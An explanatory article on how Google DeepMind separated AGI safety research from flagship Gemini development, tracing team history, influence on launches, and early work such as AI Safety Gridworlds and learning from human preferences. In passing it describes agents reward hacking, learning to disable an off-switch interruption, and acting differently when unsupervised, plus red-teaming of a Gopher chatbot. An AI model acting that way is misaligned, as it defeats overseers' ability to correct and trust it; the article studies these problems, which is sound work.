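# Google DeepMind's separation of safety research from flagship model development

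## What separation means and why it could matter

Google DeepMind is the part of Google that builds Gemini, the family of general AI models behind the company's chatbot and many of its other products. Google formed it in April 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's own AI research group, which dates from 2011. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023.

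Since 2016 DeepMind has also employed a team to study what could go badly wrong with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. For most of that time the team did research, ran tests and gave advice while others trained the company's main models. At two rival companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, some people who began in safety research later led model development. Whether DeepMind's arrangement prevented this, and what its drawbacks were, depends on what the separation means in practice.

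### How a large model is built

A 2022 hiring notice from DeepMind describes the basic steps of building a model. Engineers first pre-train the model on a task such as predicting text from the internet, which makes it highly capable but not yet very useful as an assistant. They then fine-tune it to do useful tasks, with people judging the results. Training after pre-training is usually called post-training, and it relies mainly on two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Post-training shapes much of what users notice, such as whether the model follows instructions or refuses a dangerous request. The last step is serving, which means running the finished model in data centres to answer users, often with filters that check what goes in and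 out.

A safety measure has to be added at one of these stages, where other people are already working. Rohin Shah, who heads the AGI safety team, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that Google has to produce a single set of model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and run it on a single serving system. The model must meet perhaps a hundred requirements, including speed, command of many languages and safety. Improving one tends to disrupt others unexpectedly, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. Engineers can update the filters outside the model far more easily, but filters do not solve every problem.

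Neel Nanda, who leads the team's work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), gave 80,000 Hours an example of the difficulty. If researchers found the pattern inside Gemini that corresponds to being ethical and wanted to turn it up on every query, the extra arithmetic would be tiny, but someone would have to alter complex, heavily optimised code that many other teams use. Each team would then have to work out whether the change affected them. A separate program that only reads the model's output meets much less resistance, while a new architecture would involve almost everyone. According to Nanda, the people who decide what goes into a model also want to know whether a technique solves a problem they care about, how it affects performance and what it costs to run.

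### Safety for the current product and for later systems

The Gemini Safety team does safety training for current Gemini models. Google DeepMind's job advertisement *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety* (2026) described the team as accountable for the models' safety and fairness behaviour. Its researchers post-train the models, make them harder to trick into helping with abuse, and build tests that show where they still behave badly. Most of the harms they work on are ones that users could encounter now. Shah said that before any launch, Google checks, for example, whether a model will help to write a suicide note or incite violence.

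The AGI safety team, called the AGI Safety and Alignment Team since 2024, works on more severe harm from more capable systems. In debate, a typical project, researchers train two AI systems to argue against each other about an answer while a human judges. They hope each system will expose the other's errors even when the subject is beyond the judge's understanding. This work has little immediate use for an engineer preparing to launch a model next month. Shah and Farquhar (2026) explain in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team long avoided Gemini's immediate priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. The team recently changed course because it thinks today's models probably resemble the ones that will greatly speed up AI research.

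The AI responsibility team is separate from both of these teams. Its roughly 90 members study the risks and social effects of Google's models. Google moved the team out of Google DeepMind in September 2026.

### Three lines of separation

Separation means that safety researchers have their own managers, work on their own projects, and are not responsible for the flagship model, the general model that a company's products are built on. A company can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

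In management, the separation was at most partial from 2024 to early 2026. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) describes the AGI safety team and Gemini Safety as having different jobs within one organisation under Anca Dragan. In early 2026 the company went further and advertised for someone to coordinate both Gemini's safety work and the AGI safety research (*Senior Technical Program Manager, AI Safety*).

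What people work on can vary even within one safety group. In 2022 DeepMind had two AGI safety subteams. Members of the Alignment Team could start a project once they had convinced a manager and enough collaborators, and could opt out of dealing with the rest of the company to concentrate on research. The Scalable Alignment Team worked closely with the people who pre-trained the large language models. Research on severe risks can also happen close to the product. In a 2026 advertisement, Google DeepMind described a team that builds defences against dangerous capabilities as part of Gemini Safety.

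A researcher can also be separated from responsibility for the model, spending a year on Gemini without being the person executives call when something goes wrong. Another 2026 advertisement, Google's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*, shows how the company divides this responsibility. The person hired would sit in Gemini Safety, own the path from research to production, and work with the AGI safety team to turn its alignment research into practical training. The AGI safety team contributes ideas and evidence, and someone else has to ship the result. This responsibility probably matters most for careers, since a company looking for someone to run a model will want a person who has already been responsible for one.

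### Drift and safety influence

Drift occurs when someone hired for safety research moves into a post directing a flagship model's training, general capability or scaling (making models larger, with more data and computing power). Identifying a case requires knowing what the person was hired to do and what the later post involved, which job titles, company announcements and people's own accounts usually show. A move counts as drift whatever the person's motives. They may care about safety as much as ever, and may even have taken the new post for safety's sake.

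Leaving to do safety work elsewhere is ordinary turnover, not drift. Farquhar and Shah (2026) note in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that many former members of the AGI safety team now do safety work at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. Safety training on a product is not drift either, even though it uses the same methods as the rest of post-training.

Safety research that happens to make models more capable does not count as flagship model development, though critics of AI companies often object to it. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model based on people's ratings of its answers. Koehler (2024) writes in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that many people consider it a safety technique and that it has arguably sped up the whole field. Nanda told Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that safety work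 with no path to making models more useful is probably bad safety work, because the aim is to have models do what people want. He made an exception for testing. His view is open to dispute, but it concerns the effects of research and has no bearing on who runs the model.

Dragan is hard to classify. By Shah's account, she began as head of safety and now co-leads Gemini post-training, so she clearly directs the training of a flagship model. It is less clear that she was "hired for safety research", because the organisation she led included Gemini Safety. She was therefore already responsible for part of the model, and her job was only partly separate from the product. A fair tally of drift should give the figure both with and without her.

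Safety influence is the power of safety staff to change how a model is trained, released or used. The evidence for it is a decision that came out differently because of them, such as engineers installing a monitoring technique in the live product or executives postponing a launch. Papers, headcount and praise from executives are not enough. It also matters which safety staff had the influence, since a change that Gemini Safety made on its own is weak evidence that the AGI safety team has any.

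The AGI safety team has little formal authority, though it can have influence without it. Shah described its role to 80,000 Hours as advisory. If Shah objects to a launch, the objection goes to Dragan, and if she agrees, she passes a recommendation against the launch to the next level up. If Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, disagrees, his decision stands. Shah disliked the question about a veto, which in Shah's view treats the company as an opponent, and said the job was to give decision makers the right information. That may well be a healthier way to work, but it makes the team's influence hard to measure from outside, because the public record would look much the same whether the team persuaded executives early or never asked for anything unwelcome.

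### The case for separation

The argument that separation prevents drift starts from the similarity between safety and capabilities work. Shah expects fairly normal machine-learning research to solve most alignment problems, and said that such research looks very similar to research on capabilities. A good safety researcher therefore plausibly has the skills to build models, but may have no record of doing so. For its senior post in Gemini Safety, Google preferred people with three years' experience of shipping post-training systems based on reinforcement learning, and five years of leading teams drawn from across an organisation. People get that experience by working on the product. After a few years of doing so for the sake of safety, a researcher will look very much like the person a company would ask to run the rest of post-training, while one who has spent those years on the theory of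 debate will not. Separation keeps safety researchers away from daily product work, so they don't gain the skills and promotions that follow from it.

Koehler also reports warnings that people at AI companies may come to take the risks less seriously simply because of those around them. Nanda, who has worked at Google DeepMind for years, said that holding a very different view from one's colleagues takes active effort. It takes less effort in a team with its own managers and a shared purpose. Koehler names pay as another reason people stay in jobs they have come to doubt, and pay affects staff whether or not their team is separate.

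Another argument for separation is that it lets safety researchers work on problems before they become urgent. In a 2025 hiring notice, Google DeepMind acknowledged that more pressing business takes priority over AGI safety to some degree. People responsible for the next release have to focus on it. Nanda said the AGI safety team is free to start on a problem it expects to become urgent in six or twelve months, and that a fix prepared in advance is often better than one engineers develop while a launch is on hold.

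The career argument is weak in one respect, because the same result could occur without separation. Farquhar and Shah recruit people who already believe that AGI may threaten humanity's existence, and some of them would turn down a job running Gemini however the organisation was structured. But belief alone cannot be much of a barrier, since Anthropic's founders held similar fears and built models anyway. Google DeepMind also has about 6,000 employees, many of them experienced model builders, so few leadership posts would go to safety researchers even without separation. A low rate of drift would be good evidence for the effect of separation only if these other explanations looked weak.

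### The case against separation

A safety technique protects nobody until the people who run the model adopt it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that getting a technique into a production model is much harder than deciding to work on one. Busy engineers will more readily accept finished code than a request to write it, and it helps to find allies who want the same tool for their own reasons. A separate team has to seek out the code and allies that researchers working on the model every day have close by. In December 2025, Shah told Wiblin that the AGI safety team had plenty of ideas but that putting them into practice was harder, so it now had a greater need for people who would do the obvious thing and get it into use.

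The people responsible for a flagship model also have more bargaining power than advisers. The company needs them in order to release the model, so their refusal to approve a launch is a practical problem for everyone above them, whereas the company can go ahead despite an adviser's objections.

Separation also means that safety researchers know less about how the flagship models are developed. Nanda argued that the AGI safety team is better placed than outside researchers to persuade Gemini's developers, because it knows which tests they trust, including unpublished ones, and knows to check that a monitor doesn't flag harmless requests. By the same reasoning, Gemini's own staff are better placed than the AGI safety team. In a recruitment notice, Farquhar and Shah admit that their focus on future systems probably made the team late to useful opportunities with present ones. Their admission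 carries more weight than an outsider's guess would. However, they blame the choice of research topics, which a team can get wrong under any management.

Defenders of separation can point out that a separate team inside Google still has the company's best models, information about how colleagues made them, and a great deal of computing power. In Nanda's account, most of the team's members affect safety by giving evidence and working code to a few senior colleagues, who deal with the rest of the company and whom executives trust. If that works, separation may have few drawbacks, but it depends heavily on those few people keeping their jobs and their standing.

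### What each side predicts

If separation prevents drift, former members of the AGI safety team should rarely go on to lead flagship models. Such moves should be more common where safety researchers help train the flagship, as at other companies or in Gemini Safety. They should also become more common on the AGI safety team now that it works more closely with Gemini's developers, though that could take years to show. The argument fails if people left the separate team to lead model development about as often as their counterparts elsewhere did.

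If separation reduces influence, the AGI safety team's techniques should have reached Gemini late or not at all while the team was separate, and adoption should have increased once its researchers began working alongside Gemini's developers. This claim would be much weaker if a series of techniques went quickly into Gemini during the earlier period. Both predictions could be right, since the separation that keeps a researcher from being offered the model to run may also keep that researcher from changing it.

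## 2010 to 2018: two Google laboratories start separate safety efforts

### The founders' motives

Shane Legg, who had finished a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines in 2008, brought concern about AI risk to DeepMind. In 2011 he called AI the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. When asked how likely it was that badly made AI would wipe out humanity within about a year of reaching human level, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate. He gave even odds that human-level AI would exist by 2028.

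Demis Hassabis spoke more about benefits. Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, that Hassabis expected AGI to master subjects such as cancer, climate change and economics. Hassabis first mentioned DeepMind in public in August 2010, at a conference on machines that surpass human intelligence. He wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference. Thiel later supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. One of DeepMind's founders thought AI was the century's worst danger, but Thiel had said at the 2009 conference that he worried such machines would take too long to arrive.

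Legg did not think researchers could make AGI safe before working on AGI. Researchers disagreed about what intelligence was and how a human-level machine would work, so he expected a purely abstract analysis of the dangers to be very shaky. This is a reasonable point about research, but it does not quite justify founding a company to build AGI. People can study possible designs without racing to complete one, and Legg himself feared that companies and governments might end up in an arms race.

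The founders are not a case of drift, because nobody hired them for safety research and the company's purpose was to build AGI from the start. Counting them would also make the comparison with other companies less clear, since it would mean counting everyone who founded an AI laboratory while worried about AI. But the founders show where the reasoning behind drift can come from. Someone who believes that safety depends on understanding the most advanced systems has a reason to help build them, and people with that belief ran DeepMind before it had a safety team. Separation could keep that team's members out of model development without changing what the founders did.

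### The sale to Google and the bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $600 million. Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating, hoping to gain Google's money and computing power without losing control. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it was created, under the control of an Ethics Board. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board.

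If Hodson's sources were right, DeepMind had won an unusually strong legal promise, but its practical value is much harder to judge. The companies did not publish the board members' names, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days. The board's power covered AGI, so it had no obvious say in ordinary research or in a commercial model that Google did not regard as AGI. The founders would also have been judging technology they had spent years trying to create.

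DeepMind's health division showed how little protection the rest of the company had. Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, set it up in 2016 to build an app that would warn hospital doctors when patients got worse, and he appointed a panel of outsiders to review its work. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017. According to Hodson's sources, Bracken thought the panel was mostly for show, and Suleyman scoffed when he asked for the powers of a company's non-executive directors. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this, and the panel's chairman, Julian Huppert, defended the panel by saying its members could speak freely in public. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and five days later it announced that it would absorb DeepMind's, with three days' notice to partner hospitals.

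DeepMind had some bargaining power. Many of its researchers felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Google had good reason not to drive them to a competitor. Successes such as AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, also brought Google excellent publicity. But DeepMind depended on Google's money. It lost £282 million in 2017 and £477 million in 2019.

DeepMind's founders tried for years to obtain a firmer legal guarantee of independence from Google. Parmy Olson of the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had failed. The founders had suggested a nonprofit legal structure for DeepMind, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had invested. DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks were over. Olson also reported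 that a Google council, made up mostly of senior executives, would oversee DeepMind's future work on ethical questions. DeepMind said in a public statement that it still had "operational autonomy" and Alphabet's full support.

Independence from Google would have changed who could overrule DeepMind's safety researchers and model builders, but it would not have separated the two groups, who would all still have worked for DeepMind. After the talks failed, Google's executives could still overrule a safety objection that DeepMind's leaders accepted, and much of the company's freedom depended on Hassabis's personal standing. He was chief executive until 2026, when he became chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

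### A research agenda at Google Brain

Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, instead began its safety work with the faults of existing systems. In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain. Their co-authors were Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, Paul Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI, then a new nonprofit laboratory.

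"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated the problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. Its designer might give it the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning might knock over a vase to finish faster, which would be a negative side effect. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision, which is called reward hacking. Or the designer might know the right objective but find it impractical to check often whether the robot is meeting it. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask the office staff about every object it finds. Training a system well with such limited checking is the problem of scalable oversight.

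Even with the right objective, learning can go wrong. A robot experimenting with its mop should not put it in an electrical socket, so it needs a method of safe exploration. The robot may also apply habits that worked in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous. This is an example of distributional shift, a difference between the conditions in training and those in use.

Amodei told Wiblin (2017), in episode 3 of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he had wanted to write the paper because people who worried about AI safety discussed it too abstractly for anyone to act on, while most machine-learning researchers thought the subject was about machines turning on their makers. He had worked on speech recognition, where a system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech could do terribly with a British or Indian accent without giving any warning. He wanted problems like this, which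 researchers could test immediately and which would still matter in much more powerful systems. He had since seen reward hacking at OpenAI. In a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets, an agent learned to circle a small lagoon full of targets and never finish the race.

The approach made safety research respectable to engineers, but it treated accidents mainly as faults in technical design. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the problems with real cases to look for difficulties that this framework handled poorly. For example, a company's decision to release a system despite known faults does not fit easily under any of the five headings.

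Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, welcomed the paper as a milestone, but half of its authors worked outside Brain. Amodei left for OpenAI in about July 2016, within weeks of publication. Olah was still at Google in July 2017, according to Amodei, and moved to OpenAI later. Brain seems to have been left with individual researchers interested in safety, but no team comparable to the one DeepMind was then recruiting. If Brain never put these researchers in their own unit, its management can hardly have separated them from model builders.

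Amodei's new job kept safety research close to general AI development. In July 2017 OpenAI had about 55 staff, and its safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third member due within weeks. Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI as an institution believed safety researchers had to be at the forefront of AI, where they would also be better able to build safety into the final system. He spent part of his time on work that was not strictly about safety, to keep up with where AI was going. He helped with the machine-learning side of Universe, a project that let agents learn from thousands of computer games, and saw it as a way to study how agents misbehaved in unfamiliar games. His motive was safety, but the work also gave him experience of general AI development. He later led research at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic.

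### DeepMind's first safety team

DeepMind's early safety research was more theoretical. In June 2016 the Oxford Martin School announced a joint project on switching off learning agents (*Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety*, 2016). Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had studied what happens when people repeatedly interrupt an agent that learns from reward. If interruptions reduce the agent's reward, it may learn to prevent them. Orseau and Armstrong looked for ways to keep the agent from learning from the interruptions. Orseau told the University of Oxford that the collaboration was "one of the first steps toward AI Safety research".

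By November DeepMind had hired Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega for an AI safety group, according to Business Insider India's *DeepMind has hired AI safety experts to protect us from dangerous machines* (2016), though it was unclear when the group had formed. Krakovna had a doctorate in statistics and had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks to humanity's survival. Ortega had a doctorate in machine learning. Leike came from the Future of Humanity Institute and had written a theoretical thesis under Marcus Hutter, who had also worked with Legg.

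Wiblin and Harris (2018) interviewed Leike about the new job in *#23*. The team was so small when he applied that all three founders interviewed him. It was still small in March 2018, which he attributed to a shortage of people who had research training in machine learning and wanted to work on safety. By December 2019 Leike led one of three teams in DeepMind's technical AGI group, as he said in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019).

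The company also set up DeepMind Ethics & Society in 2017. Its subjects included privacy, the economic effects of automation, and AI's morality and values, according to IBTimes UK. It was separate from the technical safety team, which ran experiments on learning agents.

That technical team had its own research topics, but its members were not cut off from the rest of the laboratory, and their skills would have been useful anywhere in it. Leike described his research on his website as "orthogonal to capability", meaning that he worked on what goals an agent should have and left its level of skill to others. Yet he told Wiblin that AI and AI safety were not really separate, since researchers used the same tools for both. He also thought newcomers worried too much about doing capability research while they built up their skills. His desk was in a large open-plan office, opposite two well-known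 professors, and he talked to colleagues in other fields every day.

Legg co-wrote both the safety team's main papers and the paper on IMPALA, a method for training agents on many machines at once.

From 2016 to 2018, DeepMind had no flagship model to separate its safety researchers from. Its best-known projects were programs that played Go and the computer game StarCraft, and Google did not base its products on them. The safety researchers gave up little influence by working on their own topics, and there was no obvious job leading a flagship model for them to move into. The fact that they stayed in research is therefore poor evidence that separation works.

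### What *AI Safety Gridworlds* tested

The team's most detailed early publication, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), introduced a set of small test environments. In each, an agent could move up, down, left or right on a board of at most ten squares by ten. In several tests, it gained 50 points for reaching a goal and lost one point per step, and a run lasted at most 100 steps.

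Each environment had a reward function, R, which the agent saw and learned to maximise, and a hidden performance function, R*, which measured what the researchers wanted, including safe behaviour. When R and R* were the same, any failure was a robustness problem, because the agent had the right goal but could not achieve it reliably. When they differed, the designers had left something out of the goal, and the researchers called this a specification problem.

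The off-switch environment is a specification problem. The path to the goal crosses a square that stops the agent half the time and holds it until the run ends. An interrupted agent keeps losing a point per step and finishes with about minus 100. The agent can earn a much higher visible reward on average by taking a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. The researchers wanted the agent to leave the button alone, so R* ignored the agent's score in interrupted runs.

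In another environment, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can take a short route that pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, or a longer route that leaves the box movable. The visible reward doesn't depend on where the box ends up, but R* deducts 10 points for leaving it in a corner and 5 for leaving it against a wall. In a third test, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. Leike and colleagues compared an agent that takes the shortcut only when unsupervised to diesel cars that ran differently during emissions tests.

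The remaining specification problem was reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a mistake in the reward function. The four robustness problems were self-modification by the agent, changes between training and testing, friendly or hostile intentions in the environment, and safe exploration during learning.

Leike and colleagues then trained two standard learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well. They struggled to reach the best possible score in the robustness problems and did badly on the hidden score in the specification problems. The researchers expected the poor hidden scores, because neither algorithm had any mechanism for pursuing a hidden goal.

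Leike and colleagues acknowledged the objection that it is unfair to mark an agent on a score it never sees. They replied that real designers will also leave things out of an objective, and that some algorithms can still find the right behaviour. They proposed the tests as a minimum standard, because an algorithm that fails in such a simple environment is unlikely to be safe in a more complicated one. Passing would prove much less, especially since each hidden score applied only to its own environment. The tests were still in use in 2026, when *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, a study from the SPAR research programme, returned to them with agents built on language models.

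"AI Safety Gridworlds" covered four of the five problems from Google Brain's agenda, so the two laboratories were sharing ideas even without a common safety team. Leike and colleagues left out the fifth, scalable oversight, because it was hard to represent on a grid. Leike was already working on scalable oversight with Amodei and Christiano.

### Learning from human preferences

In June 2017, Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown of OpenAI and Leike, Miljan Martic and Legg of DeepMind published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, which described a way to train an agent without writing a reward function. They wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily define. Their best-known example was a backflip by a simple simulated robot.

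Training goes round in a loop:

1. The agent acts, at first randomly, and the system records short video clips of what it does.
2. A person watches two clips and says which is better, or that they are about equal.
3. A neural network called the reward predictor learns to assign rewards that would explain the person's choices.
4. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the agent to earn as much of this predicted reward as it can.
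5. The agent's new behaviour supplies new clips, and the person compares those.

The third step estimates the probability that the person prefers the first clip to the second. If the predictor's rewards add up to *A* over the first clip and *B* over the second, this probability is e^*A* / (e^*A* + e^*B*). It is one half when the totals are equal and moves closer to one as the first clip's total exceeds the second's by more. Training adjusts the predictor until these probabilities fit the person's actual choices.

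The method worked on Atari games and simulated robots, with people judging less than one percent of the agent's behaviour. The researchers taught the agent new tricks such as the backflip with about an hour of a person's time. For longer training, they estimated that 5,000 comparisons would take a person roughly five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. This largely answers a worry Hodson reported, that human feedback would sacrifice the speed and scale of computer training, because the predictor rates nearly all of the behaviour and the person only has to keep it accurate.

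The predictor had to be kept accurate. Leike told Wiblin that when people stopped giving feedback partway through, the agent's behaviour kept changing until it no longer resembled anything they had judged. The predictor still gave confident scores, and the agent sometimes learned very strange behaviour that scored well. This combined two problems from the Brain agenda, distributional shift and reward hacking. Leike thought automatically detecting unfamiliar behaviour might help, but the team had not tried it. He called the project a small step in a direction that few people had explored.

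OpenAI and DeepMind had the method at the same time, and each employed half of the people who had developed it. At OpenAI it belonged to a safety team whose members also worked on general AI research. DeepMind's researchers developed it into a longer-term programme for aligning more capable agents, described in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). Leike worked on learning from human feedback at DeepMind for four years, according to episode *24* (2023) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, and became head of alignment at OpenAI in 2021, according to 80,000 Hours. Since both companies knew about the method, a lack of knowledge cannot explain why one might have used it in its main models well before the other.

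## 2019 to 2022: DeepMind's safety teams and its early language models

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind jointly showed that an agent could learn from people's preferences. DeepMind's safety researchers presented Sparrow, a general chatbot that learned this way, in September 2022. They had to build it on a large language model pre-trained to predict text, and DeepMind was slow to adopt such models. In a 2026 biography of Hassabis, Sebastian Mallaby writes that Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as brute force without intelligence. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the biography, concludes that DeepMind underestimated the benefits of scale around 2019 and fell behind for a while.

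By the end of 2021, DeepMind had trained a language model larger than OpenAI's GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, who led one of the company's safety teams in these years, helped design the model, so DeepMind did not keep safety research and model building entirely separate.

### The Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams

DeepMind had two AGI safety teams in 2022. Shah led the Alignment Team, and Irving led the Scalable Alignment Team. Irving had proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, while at OpenAI. Krakovna put the teams' combined size at about 20 to 25 full-time staff, excluding the people who worked on AGI strategy and governance under Allan Dafoe.

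The Alignment Team studied how to prevent an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. The Scalable Alignment Team worked on the problem that people may be unable to tell whether a very capable system is doing what they want. If the person judging an answer misses a subtle error and rewards the answer, training teaches the system to be convincing rather than correct. In a hiring notice of May 2022, DeepMind described the division roughly as one team coming up with approaches and the other making them work on the strongest models available.

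Shah's team ran many small projects at once. Some were conceptual, such as working out how a dangerous system might arise or comparing ways to divide the alignment problem into parts. In experiments, members studied grokking, in which a network that seems only to have memorised its training examples suddenly learns the general rule after much more training. They also tried to build examples of systems that behaved well in training but learned the wrong goal. Anyone who proposed a project had to explain how it would reduce the risk to humanity's survival. Staff otherwise had a lot of freedom, and the team included people who disagreed about what the main problem was.

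The team often decided by argument whether a technique could work on much stronger systems. This was faster than building and testing it on a large model, but the team acknowledged that this approach gave them less useful feedback from reality.

Irving's team had fewer, larger projects, which formed one plan. First, the team wanted to give human judges help, including AI systems that explain their answers, cite evidence and argue against themselves. Second, it wanted those explanations to match the systems' real reasoning, because a system could otherwise decide what to do and then invent a justification. Third, it would try to make models misbehave, a practice called red teaming, to find failures too rare to appear in normal use. The team thought each part would fail without the others. For example, a complete record of a model's reasoning might fill terabytes, so a person would still need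 help to judge it.

### Advice and internal outreach

According to the hiring notice, both teams collaborated extensively with people across DeepMind. The Alignment Team joined other groups' projects when it thought them useful, and explained its ideas to other researchers. It had recently held a two-hour workshop on alignment for more than 100 people, at least four times the two safety teams' combined staff. The Scalable Alignment Team worked more closely with other groups because its experiments on language models were concrete. It worked with the large-scale pre-training group, other language teams, DeepMind's Ethics and Society group, and Strategy and Governance.

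A recruiter has an incentive to make a team sound well connected, and a well-attended workshop shows only that colleagues were curious. The notice includes no example of a decision that either team changed.

By March 2023, the Alignment Team treated persuasion within DeepMind as a separate project. Krakovna's slides on the team's strategy listed "internal outreach", which she led, alongside projects on interpretability and on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Dafoe's Strategy and Governance team also had outreach on its list. The slides presented the Alignment Team's views and did not have DeepMind's official endorsement.

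The Alignment Team's technical plan made outreach necessary. Krakovna described training as a path through a space of possible models, some competent and harmless, others competent and catastrophic. The team hoped to find a critical point on the path, such as a moment when training rewarded deception, and apply a technique that would turn the path towards the harmless models. Only the people in charge of a training run can do this, and the team did not run DeepMind's largest models, so it had to convince the people who did. The team thought that in the most likely scenario for an AI catastrophe, decision makers might not understand the danger in time.

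In comments online, Krakovna said the safety teams could not shut down projects but could make recommendations and contribute to decisions. She thought a company culture that took alignment seriously and good relationships with key decision makers could achieve a lot. She also doubted that anyone could have complete power over a project, since the people who wanted to run it could leave and start their own company. This is a fair warning, but a veto can still have some value, because people who leave have to replace their computers, data and colleagues, and the delay might matter.

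In 2023, Shah said he expected most of his impact to come from advising a company building AGI, probably DeepMind, on how best to align its systems. He worried that a company might use a poor technique when the right experts could have suggested one that was both safer and cheaper. He and Krakovna therefore both saw influence as something the safety teams had to earn from colleagues. Krakovna thought this was harder than exchanging ideas with safety teams at other companies.

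### What safety researchers did on Gopher

DeepMind's hiring notice also listed a paper on pre-training, *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), among the Scalable Alignment Team's work. The paper described Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, or weights, trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Gopher beat earlier language models on about 81 percent of the tasks that had comparable results.

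The paper lists what each of its 80 authors did. Irving is one of six people credited with designing the model and the training strategy, and one of two credited with low-precision training. He also worked on the dialogue experiments, helped write the introduction and discussion, and was one of the project's research advisers.

DeepMind's researchers trained Gopher at low precision to save memory. The model's parameters, together with the records that the training algorithm keeps about them, took up 2.5 tebibytes. Each core of Google's chips had 16 gibibytes, so just holding the model took the memory of 160 cores. The researchers stored each parameter in 16 bits instead of the more accurate 32. But training changes parameters by tiny amounts, and with so few bits, ordinary rounding can erase a change. They therefore used stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the result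 is right on average. For example, a value three tenths of the way from one storable number to the next rounds up 30 percent of the time. The team later found that this did not fully match the performance of more precise training.

This was ordinary model engineering with no particular connection to safety. Irving, who led a safety team, was doing the same sort of work as the people whose job was to build Gopher. It does not count as drift, because he went on leading safety research and Google did not base its products on Gopher. But in 2021 DeepMind clearly had no rule keeping safety researchers out of pre-training.

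It is harder to say how many others worked on both safety and Gopher, because Rae and colleagues did not label authors by team. Vladimir Mikulik, who worked on Gopher's dialogue experiments, led interpretability research on the Alignment Team by March 2023, so safety researchers outside Irving's group probably also worked with large models.

Rae and colleagues gave a safety reason for building Gopher and called it "a central motivation of our work". They argued that a machine can do what people want in subtle cases only if it can discuss with them what they want. Several proposals for supervising advanced AI, including debate, use language to split a hard judgement into smaller ones that a person can check. Researchers need a strong model for this because a weak one can't follow the discussion.

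This is close to Legg's earlier belief that nobody could make AGI safe without working on it. It is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to capable models, but a weaker one for having them build the models, particularly at a company where dozens of other people were already doing so. Irving's help may have made Gopher arrive sooner or perform better, and if faster progress is dangerous, that counts against the safety argument for his involvement.

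Rae and colleagues also argued in the paper that developers could deal with many harms better after pre-training. Companies rarely train large models because of the expense, so a mistake made in pre-training can last until the next model, while developers can revise later fixes quickly. The right behaviour also depends on the use. A chatbot should avoid abusive language, but a translation program may have to reproduce it and a filter has to recognise it. If the argument is right, safety researchers lose little by leaving pre-training to others, provided they have a say in the later work. Rae and colleagues admitted that the claim needed testing.

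Gopher gave early evidence that simple fixes were not enough. The researchers turned it into a chatbot by starting each conversation with a description of a respectful, polite and inclusive assistant. The chatbot could discuss cell biology quite well, but it also said that Naomi Osaka had won the 2021 US Open tennis title, which Emma Raducanu won, and that no country in South America speaks French. When asked whether it was unsure about any of its answers, it said no. In a red-teaming project that the Scalable Alignment Team listed as its own, Ethan Perez and colleagues used Gopher to write questions that would make the chatbot misbehave. The chatbot told discriminatory jokes, insulted the user, and sometimes mentioned that it had been instructed to avoid a topic just before discussing it.

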